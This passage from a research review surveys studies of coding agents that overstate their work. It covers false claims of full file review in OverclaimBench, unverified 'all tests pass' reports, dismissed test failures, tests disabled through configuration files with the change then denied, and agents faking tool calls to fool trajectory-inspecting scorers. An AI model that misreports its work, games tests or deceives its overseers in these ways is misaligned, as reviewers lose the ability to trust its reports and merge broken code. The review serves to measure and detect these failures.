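| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back | The developer's objection and the surrounding conversation |
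| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | 435 reports, one per session | The conversation and tool records up to the report |
| Transluce | 1.8% (severe cases only) | SWE-chat sessions | The session transcript |

Transluce's 1.8% figure is low because it counts only severe cases. The lab had Claude Opus 5 judge whether a user who read only the agent's prose would get a false picture of the work. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is stricter about untested claims than Yang and colleagues' rule. An agent's statement that something works can count as overselling if the transcript contains no check where one would belong. But a case was severe only if it was flagrant, such as invented results, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The lab also had a second model argue against each severe verdict before accepting it.

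In one of the rubric's examples of a severe case, a tool that was supposed to ask the user 16 questions returned an empty answer every time. The agent made up the user's choices and committed them as a record of the user's decisions. In a milder example that still counts as overselling, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page.

One false claim shows how the four methods differ. Suppose the agent in the upload example reports "Fixes the reported timeouts" without testing a large file, and the server still closes the connection after 30 seconds.

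- Gong and colleagues' formula would not flag a PR description with this sentence, because its length and vocabulary suit a bug fix.
- Yang and colleagues' annotators would call it unfaithful if the agent had seen the 30-second limit in a configuration file, and would otherwise have to decide how much the word "fixes" promises.
- Tang and colleagues would count it only if the developer tried an upload, watched it fail and complained in the chat.
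- Transluce's judge would probably call it overselling, but would call it severe only if, for instance, the untested change went into production.

Tang and colleagues' figure also differs from the others because it measures self-reporting's share of developers' complaints, not the rate of false reports. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 372 contain an unfaithful claim. Developers object to 50 of those 372 and make 171 other complaints, about problems such as ignored instructions and broken code. Self-reporting accounts for 50 of the 221 complaints, or 22.6%, even though 37.2% of the reports are unfaithful. If the agents became better at following instructions and the other complaints fell to 100, self-reporting's share would rise to 33% even if the number of false reports stayed the same.

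Three of the four studies use SWE-chat sessions, so they are also less independent than they appear in the table. If Entire's users are unusual in what they ask of agents or how closely they watch them, all three studies have the same bias.

### False claims that nobody noticed

Tang and colleagues' method cannot detect a false claim if the developer believed it, or noticed it and corrected the problem by hand without comment. A rough comparison suggests that the method misses many false claims. Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues read one report from each session they sampled and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of them. If the two sets of sessions are comparable, developers let more than half of the reports with unfaithful claims pass without a visible objection.

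That estimate could be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues filtered strictly, so they missed some objections. They discarded about 4,900 candidate episodes because the agent might have acted outside the recorded chat, including some where the agent claimed to have updated a file and they could not tell from the log whether it had. Baumann and colleagues, who used a looser definition, found that users pushed back in about 46% of turns in Claude Code sessions. Developers may also have noticed minor errors without mentioning them. On the other hand, most sessions probably contain more than one report, and Yang and colleagues would have found more unfaithful claims if they had read them all.

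Yang and colleagues' random sample is the better source on unnoticed false claims, because the annotators didn't need a complaint to find a problem. They could read the code and tool output, but they could not restore the original projects and run anything, and they judged each report by the records that came before it. If the 30-second limit is in a server file that the agent never opened, nothing in the trajectory contradicts the claim that the timeouts are fixed. The same goes for "No other callers are affected" when the affected caller is in another team's repository. To catch these falsehoods, researchers need tasks where they know what the finished work should look like and can test for it with a program.

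## How often do agents overclaim in controlled tests, and why?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on file-review tasks that the models could have finished. The test, OverclaimBench, checks for overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. About 55% of the reports misled the reader about how much the agent had read. That rate is higher than the 37% that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions, but Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks long and tedious. It is much less clear why agents overclaim than how often they do it under these conditions.

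### Five reviews with a known list of files

Earlier controlled tests often made the task impossible, for instance by breaking a tool or withholding a file, and checked whether the agent admitted failure. Every task in OverclaimBench is feasible. The agent gets a folder of files and has to write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files, 4 planted defects)
- an infrastructure review (100 files, 1 defect)
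- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files, 4 defects)
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files, 3 defects)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files, 3 defects)

Every proprietary model tested could fit all of a task's material in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The proofs fill 76% of the smallest of these windows, and the other tasks fill 27% or less. The prompts contain no pressure to claim success, and they include a request for the agent to report how it scoped its review.

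Smyth and colleagues used tool calls to measure which files an agent had read. They counted a file as touched if a tool's output included at least one line found in no other file. The agent could open the file, run a search that returned the line, or leave the reading to a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work). Seeing only the file's name in a listing did not count.

If an agent missed any file, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It then classified the report by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading.

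The planted defects are problems that the brief should mention. In the security audit, the billing service stores full payment-card numbers and returns them to callers. In the infrastructure review, somebody has switched off the response to a fraud alarm. Before running any agents, the researchers recorded which lines a reader needs to identify each defect. They also checked that a model reports the defect when it sees only the files containing those lines, and stops reporting it once they repair it.

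Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

### Who admitted the gap

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those 774 runs (52.8%), left the gap unmentioned in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). The false claims and unmentioned gaps add up to 622 misleading reports, which is 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs. The 54.6% figure is more useful to a reader who has a report but doesn't know whether the review was complete.

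| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Admitted gap | Gap unmentioned | Claimed full review | Misleading share of incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
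| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Some of the false claims are extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files and reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and told the user it had read all 221, "not a sample". One of the 46 files it skipped contained a defect that its report missed. Smyth and colleagues picked these runs because the wording was unambiguous and the coverage low, so they aren't typical. But agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it.

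Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete reviews, but small gaps between models in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5's rate, for example, could be anywhere from about 46% to 71% because of chance alone. Gemini's row covers only the two text tasks, which have the most files. The proprietary models also ran in four different tools, one for each maker, and the tool may affect how much an agent reads. The hosting company seems to matter too, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects when Baidu served it and 42% when Novita did.

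The judge assessed each of the 774 reports eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or just failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the total counted as misleading. But consistent verdicts can still differ from a human reader's, and the judge belongs to the same model family as three of the models it judged.

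The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. All five tasks are also reviews, not programming jobs, so the results apply most directly to claims about what an agent has looked at, such as "No other callers are affected" in the upload example. They also apply to an agent reviewing another agent's PR.

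### Is it wrong to skip files?

A competent security auditor with 100 files to review and a one-page report to write might read the login and payment code closely, search the rest for known security problems, and never open the currency table. On this view, the 67.9% mostly reflects sensible decisions about where to look.

That is a fair objection to treating 67.9% as a failure rate, but it is less persuasive against the 54.6%, because an agent that reads selectively can say so. In one run of the release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the other 120 or so for specific problems, which it named. It had touched only 167 of the 221 files, and the judge recorded an admission. The prompt asks how the agent scoped its review, so the answer should include this information.

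The objection is strongest for the 213 reports that didn't mention the gap. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", and listed the routes it had traced and the code it had inspected. Every number was true, but the model never received the contents of 85 files, because compiling a file doesn't show it to the agent. Some readers would assume that the agent had read all 221 modules, though a careful one might notice that it never said so. If we count none of these 213 reports as overclaims, 409 explicit false claims remain, or 35.9% of all runs.

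The measure is also lenient, because it counts a file as touched if the agent read a single line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines, and its run counts as complete. A stricter definition of reading would count some of these reports as overclaims and raise the rate above 54.6%.

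### The defects in the unread files

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. These percentages are shares of individual defects, although the paper's discussion describes the ratio in terms of the chance of missing at least one defect in a run.

| Type of report | Chances to report a defect | Missed | Share missed |
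|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 342 | 32.4% |
| Gap unmentioned | 650 | 273 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full review | 1,237 | 720 | 58.2% |
| Admitted gap | 478 | 367 | 76.8% |

The false claim itself adds little to this ratio. Across all incomplete reviews, agents missed 57.5% of the defects (1,360 of 2,365), almost the same share as when they falsely claimed a full review. They missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

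A user who believes a false claim that the agent read everything has no reason to check what it skipped. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects are hard to spot. But in one of those reports, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones the main gap, so the user knows which proofs still need to be read.

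Even a true claim of full coverage doesn't guarantee that an agent found every defect. Agents that touched every file still missed almost a third of the defects. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, some runs certified it after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. Those runs also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

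### Sharing the reading among subagents

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more accurately when they can divide the work. Six models, three from the Claude family and three from the GPT-5.6 family, did the same five tasks under two instructions. One required the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents, and the other prohibited it. There were 600 runs under each instruction.

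When agents used subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that using subagents improves coverage but doesn't make agents more honest.

Requiring subagents looks better when misleading reports are counted over all 600 runs. The percentages for the six models imply that it cut such reports from 276 to 183, or from 46% of runs to about 31%.

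The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is hard to interpret because the instruction also changed which reviews were incomplete. Perhaps delegation completed the reviews whose gaps an agent would otherwise have admitted. For Claude Opus 5, only 6 incomplete reviews were left to compare with 28. For the GPT-5.6 family, the misleading share was above 90% under both instructions.

The wording of the request may also matter. In the main test, Claude Opus 5 never used subagents and left files unread in 61 of 100 runs. In the experiment, the instruction that prohibited subagents also included the words "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself". Claude Opus 5 then left files unread in 28 of 100 runs, and misleading reports fell from 36 to 21. It worked alone both times, so the added wording is a likely reason it left files unread less often.

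### Final reports from agents that built software

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a second controlled study, describes a benchmark in which a coding agent builds or improves another agent to meet a written requirement. The researchers ran five models in Codex and compared each coding agent's final report with what it had done, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received while working. AI tools proposed labels for these comparisons, and the researchers reviewed them.

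In the tasks that required a new agent, 42 of 50 runs ended with a final report, and the record contradicted 6 of the 42. In the tasks that required improving an existing agent's score, 19 of 25 runs ended with a report, and the record contradicted 3 of the 19. In total, the record contradicted 9 of 61 reports, or 15%.

All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that asserted completion, a rate of 22.5%. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. If contradictions were equally likely in both kinds of report, all nine would fall among the completion claims only about 1.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that admissions are more trustworthy than claims of success, but 21 reports can't establish that admissions are always accurate. Even if 13% of admissions were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no errors about one time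 in twenty.

In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the coding agent said that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished bug-repair program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent validated and said that all citations resolved. In the previous round's feedback, both example cases had scored 5 out of 100 and had no matching citations.

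The 15% can't be compared with OverclaimBench's 54.6%, because Wang and colleagues count only contradictions, not omissions. They also don't treat a report as false just because the software later fails on new cases. Only three of the 50 new agents scored above 50 out of 100 on those cases, so at least 20 of the 23 reports claiming completion were about software that scored 50 or less. Most of those reports still passed the audit, because nothing the coding agent had seen contradicted them.

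Software that coding agents deliver can also misreport what it has done. In a third group of tasks, the coding agents added features to existing agent products, and Wang and colleagues checked what the modified products reported while running. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a product, the product reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, when it had not applied it at all.

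### What developers and METR report

AI developers now look for overclaiming in their own models and describe it in system cards, which they publish to document a model's testing and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score "false completion claims". They also quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

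The company reporting these findings tests its own models, chooses the scenarios and decides what to publish, and it may define a false claim differently from others. Its admission that a model makes false claims is more credible than a claim of improvement, because it has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

Anthropic has since released newer models than those in OverclaimBench. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claims its best results so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and says its alignment tests now include longer tasks and impossible ones. Both additions are relevant because agents have more opportunity to leave a long task unfinished, and can report accurately on an impossible one only by admitting they didn't complete it. But a score for general behaviour can't be converted into a rate of false completion claims.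 In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer communication doesn't show that the models' completion claims are true.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and found more cheating on its hardest tasks, according to Smyth and colleagues' summary of its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026.

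METR's later investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories. Anyone who checks reports against trajectories therefore needs a log that the agent can't write to. OverclaimBench would be hard to fool this way, because an agent gets credit for a file only when text unique to that file appears in a tool's output.

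### Why agents might overstate

Agents stop before they have finished and then don't say so, and these two failures may have different causes. On early stopping, Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to quit while they still had time, and others in which agents left much of their tool allowance unused. Neither result explains why an agent would then write that it had read everything.

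One popular explanation for the false claim is that training rewards apparent success. Developers train agents partly by reinforcing the task attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader sees only the final report, "I read all 240 proofs" may score better than "I read 74 of them", and the agent learns to claim reading it didn't do. Some parts of this account have experimental support. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which human raters judged assertive answers to be more factual even though they weren't, and in which training on human feedback improved models' ability to convince evaluators more than it improved their accuracy.

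The most direct evidence about the cause concerns an older model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This diagnosis deserves weight because OpenAI can see its own training process, but it covers only one model and comes from that model's maker. Smyth and colleagues say similar pressure may have caused the overclaims in their own study, but they did not test this.

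They also suggest a variant in which no grader needs to have rewarded a false report. Suppose every training task involves ten files, and the agent always reads all ten and truthfully says so. Training would then reinforce the habit of reporting what it did and the habit of saying it read everything equally. The two habits would produce different reports only when the agent stops early, such as after reading 74 of 240 files. This is also conjecture, and it would call for a different remedy. A grader that reads the whole trajectory would catch an agent that had been rewarded for bluffing, but it would find nothing to correct on the ten-file tasks.

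Agents may also overclaim because they write the report from their plan, or from a poor memory of the work, instead of from the record. Several of the cases that Wang and colleagues describe fit this. In one, GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round of work, but the benchmark had delivered the third-round version because it scored best, and that version contained none of them. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. That mistake made its work look worse, so a habit of exaggerating would not explain it. However, the same report left out four tasks whose scores had fallen.

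Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for the false claims in OverclaimBench. An agent that read 230 of 240 files could lose track of the other ten, but an agent that opened only one could hardly misremember reading the other 239. If memory were the main cause, false claims should be more common in nearly complete reviews, and they weren't. It remains possible that agents wrote from their plans, because an agent that listed all 240 files and meant to read them could later report that it had.

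A faulty memory should also lead agents to understate their work sometimes, but OverclaimBench can't show whether they do, because its judge never saw the reports from runs that touched every file. An agent that read everything and said it had read half would go unnoticed.

Agents overclaimed in OverclaimBench even though its tasks were possible and its prompts didn't push them to claim success, so neither condition is necessary for overclaiming. An agent can also overclaim without intending to deceive anyone, because the definition depends only on what the agent did and what it reported. None of the explanations above requires a motive to mislead.

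A subagent might skip half of its files but send back a summary that implies it read them all, which the main agent then repeats to the user. Anthropic's acknowledgement about Opus 5 suggests that this happens. Such errors can't be the main cause of overclaiming in OverclaimBench, because Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three GPT-5.6 models overclaimed often in the main test without using subagents.

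When the experiment required delegation, explicit false claims fell from about 207 to 98, while reports that did not mention the gap rose from about 69 to 85. Perhaps the main agent was less likely to say "I read every file" when subagents had done the reading, or perhaps it had no information about what they had skipped. Smyth and colleagues counted the main agent's and subagents' reading together and did not report whether the subagents' summaries were accurate. Some of the false claims may therefore have originated with the main agent, and others may have been copied from a summary it had no evidence against.

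## What does a report that all tests pass establish?

In the upload example, the agent reports that all 212 tests pass. A reviewer who takes this as a reason to merge is relying on six statements. A complete log of the test run can confirm only some of them, because it records what the agent ran and the results, but not whether the tests were good enough to find a mistake.

| Statement | What would confirm it | How it can fail |
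|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | The test command and its output, in the trajectory or in CI | The program crashes before any test starts |
| It ran all of them | The numbers of tests run, skipped and excluded, compared with the project's usual total | The agent runs one file, or leaves out tests that need a network |
| It ran them on the delivered version | A test record that names the same commit as the PR | The agent edits the code after the pass, or pushes it to the wrong place |
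| It read the output correctly | The full, unfiltered output | The agent overlooks errors or dismisses them as old |
| Nobody weakened the tests | The diff of the test files and their configuration, or a run of the original tests on the new code | A configuration file switches off the failing test |
| The tests cover the requirement | A test of the requested behaviour that fails on the old code and passes on the new | The tests use a stand-in for the server, so they never meet its 30-second limit |

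### Runs with tests missing

Agents usually run tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests on real Python projects and checked each submission with hidden tests. The agents started a test program before 97% of the 55,487 submissions.

Starting a test program doesn't guarantee that any test runs. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent, built on the small open model Devstral, that was repairing the web framework Django. The agent edited a function that the test program also calls on startup, and the edit used a name the agent hadn't imported. Both requested test suites crashed before running any tests, but the agent still claimed a fix. When Gao used the original function for startup only, the tests ran on the agent's code and failed.

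An agent may also run only some of the tests. In about one in six of 600 submissions that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, the agent apparently ran only checks narrower than the project's existing tests, such as a script it had just written. Running narrower checks is often sensible during the work, and reporting their results is harmless if the agent says what it left out. In one chain, GPT-5.6 reported that 152 tests passed "when excluding the two preexisting unrelated progress-rendering failures". A reviewer can check those two failures, but wouldn't have known about them if the agent had written only "all tests pass".

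### Passing tests on another version

Agents often keep working after their tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a study of when agents should stop, found that the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its tests first passed. Among runs where the tests had passed and a stopping rule would have ended the work, the model changed the code afterwards in 10% of cases when run with one tool and 40% with another. It may have tested again after those edits, so these figures don't measure how often a reported pass was out of date. But a reviewer who finds a pass in the log needs to check that no edit follows it.

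An agent can also push the tested code to the wrong place. In a case from Yang and colleagues' study of false reports, an agent had to update a PR that came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had pushed the result to a new branch in the main repository, so the PR still lacked the work. The user noticed because the PR page continued to show conflicts. The tests really had passed, and they would have passed again on the agent's machine. The error itself was visible only in the PR's list of commits.

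Another agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on showed an older commit, because the old process was still running and the new build had not started. The service would have looked healthy even if the fix had been broken.

### Misread and dismissed output

An agent that runs the right command on the right version can still misread the output. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran Biome, a linter, which checks code for errors and style problems without executing it. The agent filtered the output to lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The "Checked" line means only that Biome ran and changed nothing, and it can appear alongside a list of errors. Quoting it in the report would have helped only a reviewer who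 knew this.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) gives an example of a false report that a reviewer could catch from the test output without specialist knowledge. A user asked an agent to check whether the tests passed. The run ended with 1,426 passes, 15 skipped tests and 4 errors, but the agent replied, "All tests passed successfully."

Agents also dismiss test failures that they have seen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten agents build software features in stages and compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. That explanation is reasonable for many failures, and it is easy to check by running the same test on the starting code. The agents ran this check in 23 of the 321 stages.

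Some of these dismissals hide the mistake a reviewer is looking for. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests. In at least 43 of them, about one in seven, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the agent's last result for that test was also a failure. A reader of the full log could have found the problem in those submissions without running anything.

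### Tests that the agent wrote or changed

When a coding agent reports that all tests pass, it is increasingly likely to have written or changed some of those tests itself. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agent PRs that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The study used the popular repositories in AIDev and identified test files by name, so it could not assess how good the tests were.

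Later commits often revised these tests. Among PRs that touched test files only in the initial submission, the share with a later change to one of those files ranged from 4% for Codex to 59% for Devin. Haque and colleagues interpret these revisions as a sign that the first tests were insufficient. That may be right, but tests also change when a reviewer asks for different behaviour, and the data don't show whether a person or the agent made the later commits.

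An agent that misunderstands a request can put the same misunderstanding into the code and the new test. It can also write a test that checks very little. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measured the second problem with deliberately faulty copies of each program. The setup that most often produced a passing test did so for 82.8% of tasks, but its test also caught the faults that the developers' own test caught for only 33.8% of tasks. Most of the inadequate tests ran the faulty code but didn't check enough of the result to detect the fault.

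Changes to existing tests deserve more suspicion because they can turn a failure into a pass without any repair. Someone can delete the failing comparison, mark the test as skipped, or disable it from another file. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a simulated colleague disables a failing test from another file and asks an agent to approve the merge. The CI history shows 12 passes and 1 failure, then a commit that adds a configuration file for "isolated diagnostics", then 12 passes. The agent, based on gpt-oss-120b, read this history but never opened the file. It told the team that it had run the full suite, that 12 tests had passed, and that "No test was disabled." The drop from 13 tests to 12 was reason enough to check whether one had been disabled. CI could not reveal the disabled test because it used the same configuration file.

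Agents can make tests pass by cheating. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing special cases for the tested inputs. Leading models of the time often did so. The results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in normal work, because the tasks left no honest way to pass and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

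A little evidence suggests that crude tampering is rare when the task is possible. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened the work of four coding agents and found no added skip markers. It also found no case where the agent's version of the project passed while the original tests failed on it. This was a narrow screen by a single author, but a reviewer can copy the method by running the test files from before the change on the new code. The method raises false alarms when the request was to change behaviour that the old tests check.

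### Honest tests that miss the requirement

Most of the failures above leave a trace in the log or the diff. A failure is harder for a reviewer to spot when the agent ran legitimate tests and read the results correctly, but the tests had little to do with the problem.

One agent in Yang and colleagues' study was rebuilding a plugin that hung on startup in the coding tool OpenCode. It tested the plugin with a mock client, which imitates the real service, and initialisation took 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin should "start normally", but it hung again when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the report should have given the mock-client result, which was all the test established, and added that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

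A test can also use the real component but miss the condition in which the code fails. Another task required a database table to have the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether it was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But neither test used a table that already had a key made of several columns, and for such a table the code stopped before it added any missing indexes.

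In a Django repair that Gao traced, the test covered the right operation but passed for the wrong reason. Programs often hold text briefly before sending it out, and a "flush" sends it immediately. The request was to make an explicit flush command work. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder instead made every write flush automatically and left the command ineffective. The test wrote some text, called the command, wrote more text, and checked that a flush had happened at some point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. This was Django's official test, not the agent's, which shows that human-written tests can also miss such an error.

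Trying to make every test pass can lead an agent to undo behaviour that users requested. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, Claude Fable 5 had to add one function. Two of the project's tests were already failing because they expected an output format that earlier requests had replaced. The agent confirmed that the failures predated its work, then restored the old format so that the tests would pass. It correctly reported that all 87 tests passed, but it had undone behaviour that two earlier requests had specified.

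Telling agents to write a test for every requirement would help only to a limited extent. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' study, stages whose tests addressed every acceptance criterion passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the tests addressed only some. The researchers sampled 60 stages in which the agent had tested every criterion, passed its own tests and still failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet, but the agent's test for that requirement had the wrong expected answer.

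Some requirements aren't written in any specification. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 tasks where the original developers' change had introduced a defect that a later PR repaired. Eleven models attempted the original tasks. On average, they passed the tests for the task 60.7% of the time, but passed those tests and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. About three-quarters of the changes that passed the task's tests therefore failed the tests for the defect. That rate can't apply to ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues chose tasks on which the developers' own tests had missed a defect.

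### How much should a pass change a reviewer's mind?

Passing tests are evidence that a change is correct only to the extent that incorrect changes pass less often than correct ones. The following calculation, whose inputs are all assumed, illustrates the size of this effect.

Suppose that 70% of an agent's changes are right, and that the agent reports a pass for 95% of the right changes and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 700 are right and 665 of these come with a reported pass. The other 300 are wrong and 180 of these come with one too. A reviewer who sees a reported pass is looking at one of 845 changes, of which 665 are right:

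P(right | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.79

| Source of the pass | Right changes that pass (assumed) | Wrong changes that pass (assumed) | Probability that a passing change is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 95% | 60% | 0.79 |
| Independent CI | 95% | 25% | 0.90 |
| An agent that always reports a pass | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

The agent's report raises the reviewer's probability that the change is right from 0.70 to 0.79, and a pass from independent CI raises it to 0.90. If the agent always reports a pass, the reviewer learns nothing from the report. With the first set of numbers, a missing pass is much more informative than a reported one. Only 35 right changes and 120 wrong ones lack a reported pass, so the probability that such a change is right falls to 0.23.

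If CI runs the same 212 tests that the agent ran, a wrong change that passed them the first time will pass them again. Once the reviewer has the CI result, the agent's report of the same tests therefore adds almost no evidence that the change is correct.

Measured results suggest that the assumed 60% may be generous to agents. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, 8.6% of all submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. Evidence that weak would raise the reviewer's 0.70 only to 0.71. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' study, 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of those that ended with a passing test run, which would raise 0.70 to 0.72. Both studies looked at test runs that had really passed, so an agent's unsupported claim that its tests passed can hardly be stronger evidence.

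Cuadron and Gupta found the opposite in a smaller comparison, which sampled 300 wrong and 300 accepted submissions from five models. The agent had finished with a passing test run and then claimed success in 61.3% of the wrong submissions and 49.7% of the accepted ones. Taken literally, this combination should make a reviewer slightly more suspicious. But nearly half of the gap comes from one model, Claude Fable 5, and the result also depends on which models tend to write a closing message.

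Testing still helps agents, because they fix many of the mistakes it reveals before submitting their work. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones their tests can't detect, which would explain why a pass is such weak evidence that finished work is correct. The benchmarks may also somewhat understate the value of a pass as evidence. When a second model reran 1,733 of Cuadron and Gupta's 4,787 failures, it attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. The agent's own tests could not reasonably have predicted those failures.

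The 25% assumed for CI isn't constant either. CI runs the tests on the version in the PR and keeps the output, so it deals with skipped runs, later edits and misread results. But it normally takes the test files from the PR too, so it doesn't detect weakened or irrelevant tests. It can also report a pass when some checks never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release check that reported a pass for two weeks of builds, although one part had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. The pass meant only that no violation had been observed, and a check that never ran couldn't produce one.

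Researchers could measure the rate, rather than assume 60%, by collecting PR descriptions that claim passing tests and comparing each with the CI result for the same commit. No published study seems to have done this, though the literature is growing so fast that one could easily have escaped notice. Part of the data is available. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analysed the CI results of 6,337 agent PRs and counted a PR as successful only if every check succeeded. A comparison with testing claims would need to separate test results from other checks, because a PR can fail CI over its formatting while all its tests pass.

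## Do inaccurate descriptions mislead human reviewers?

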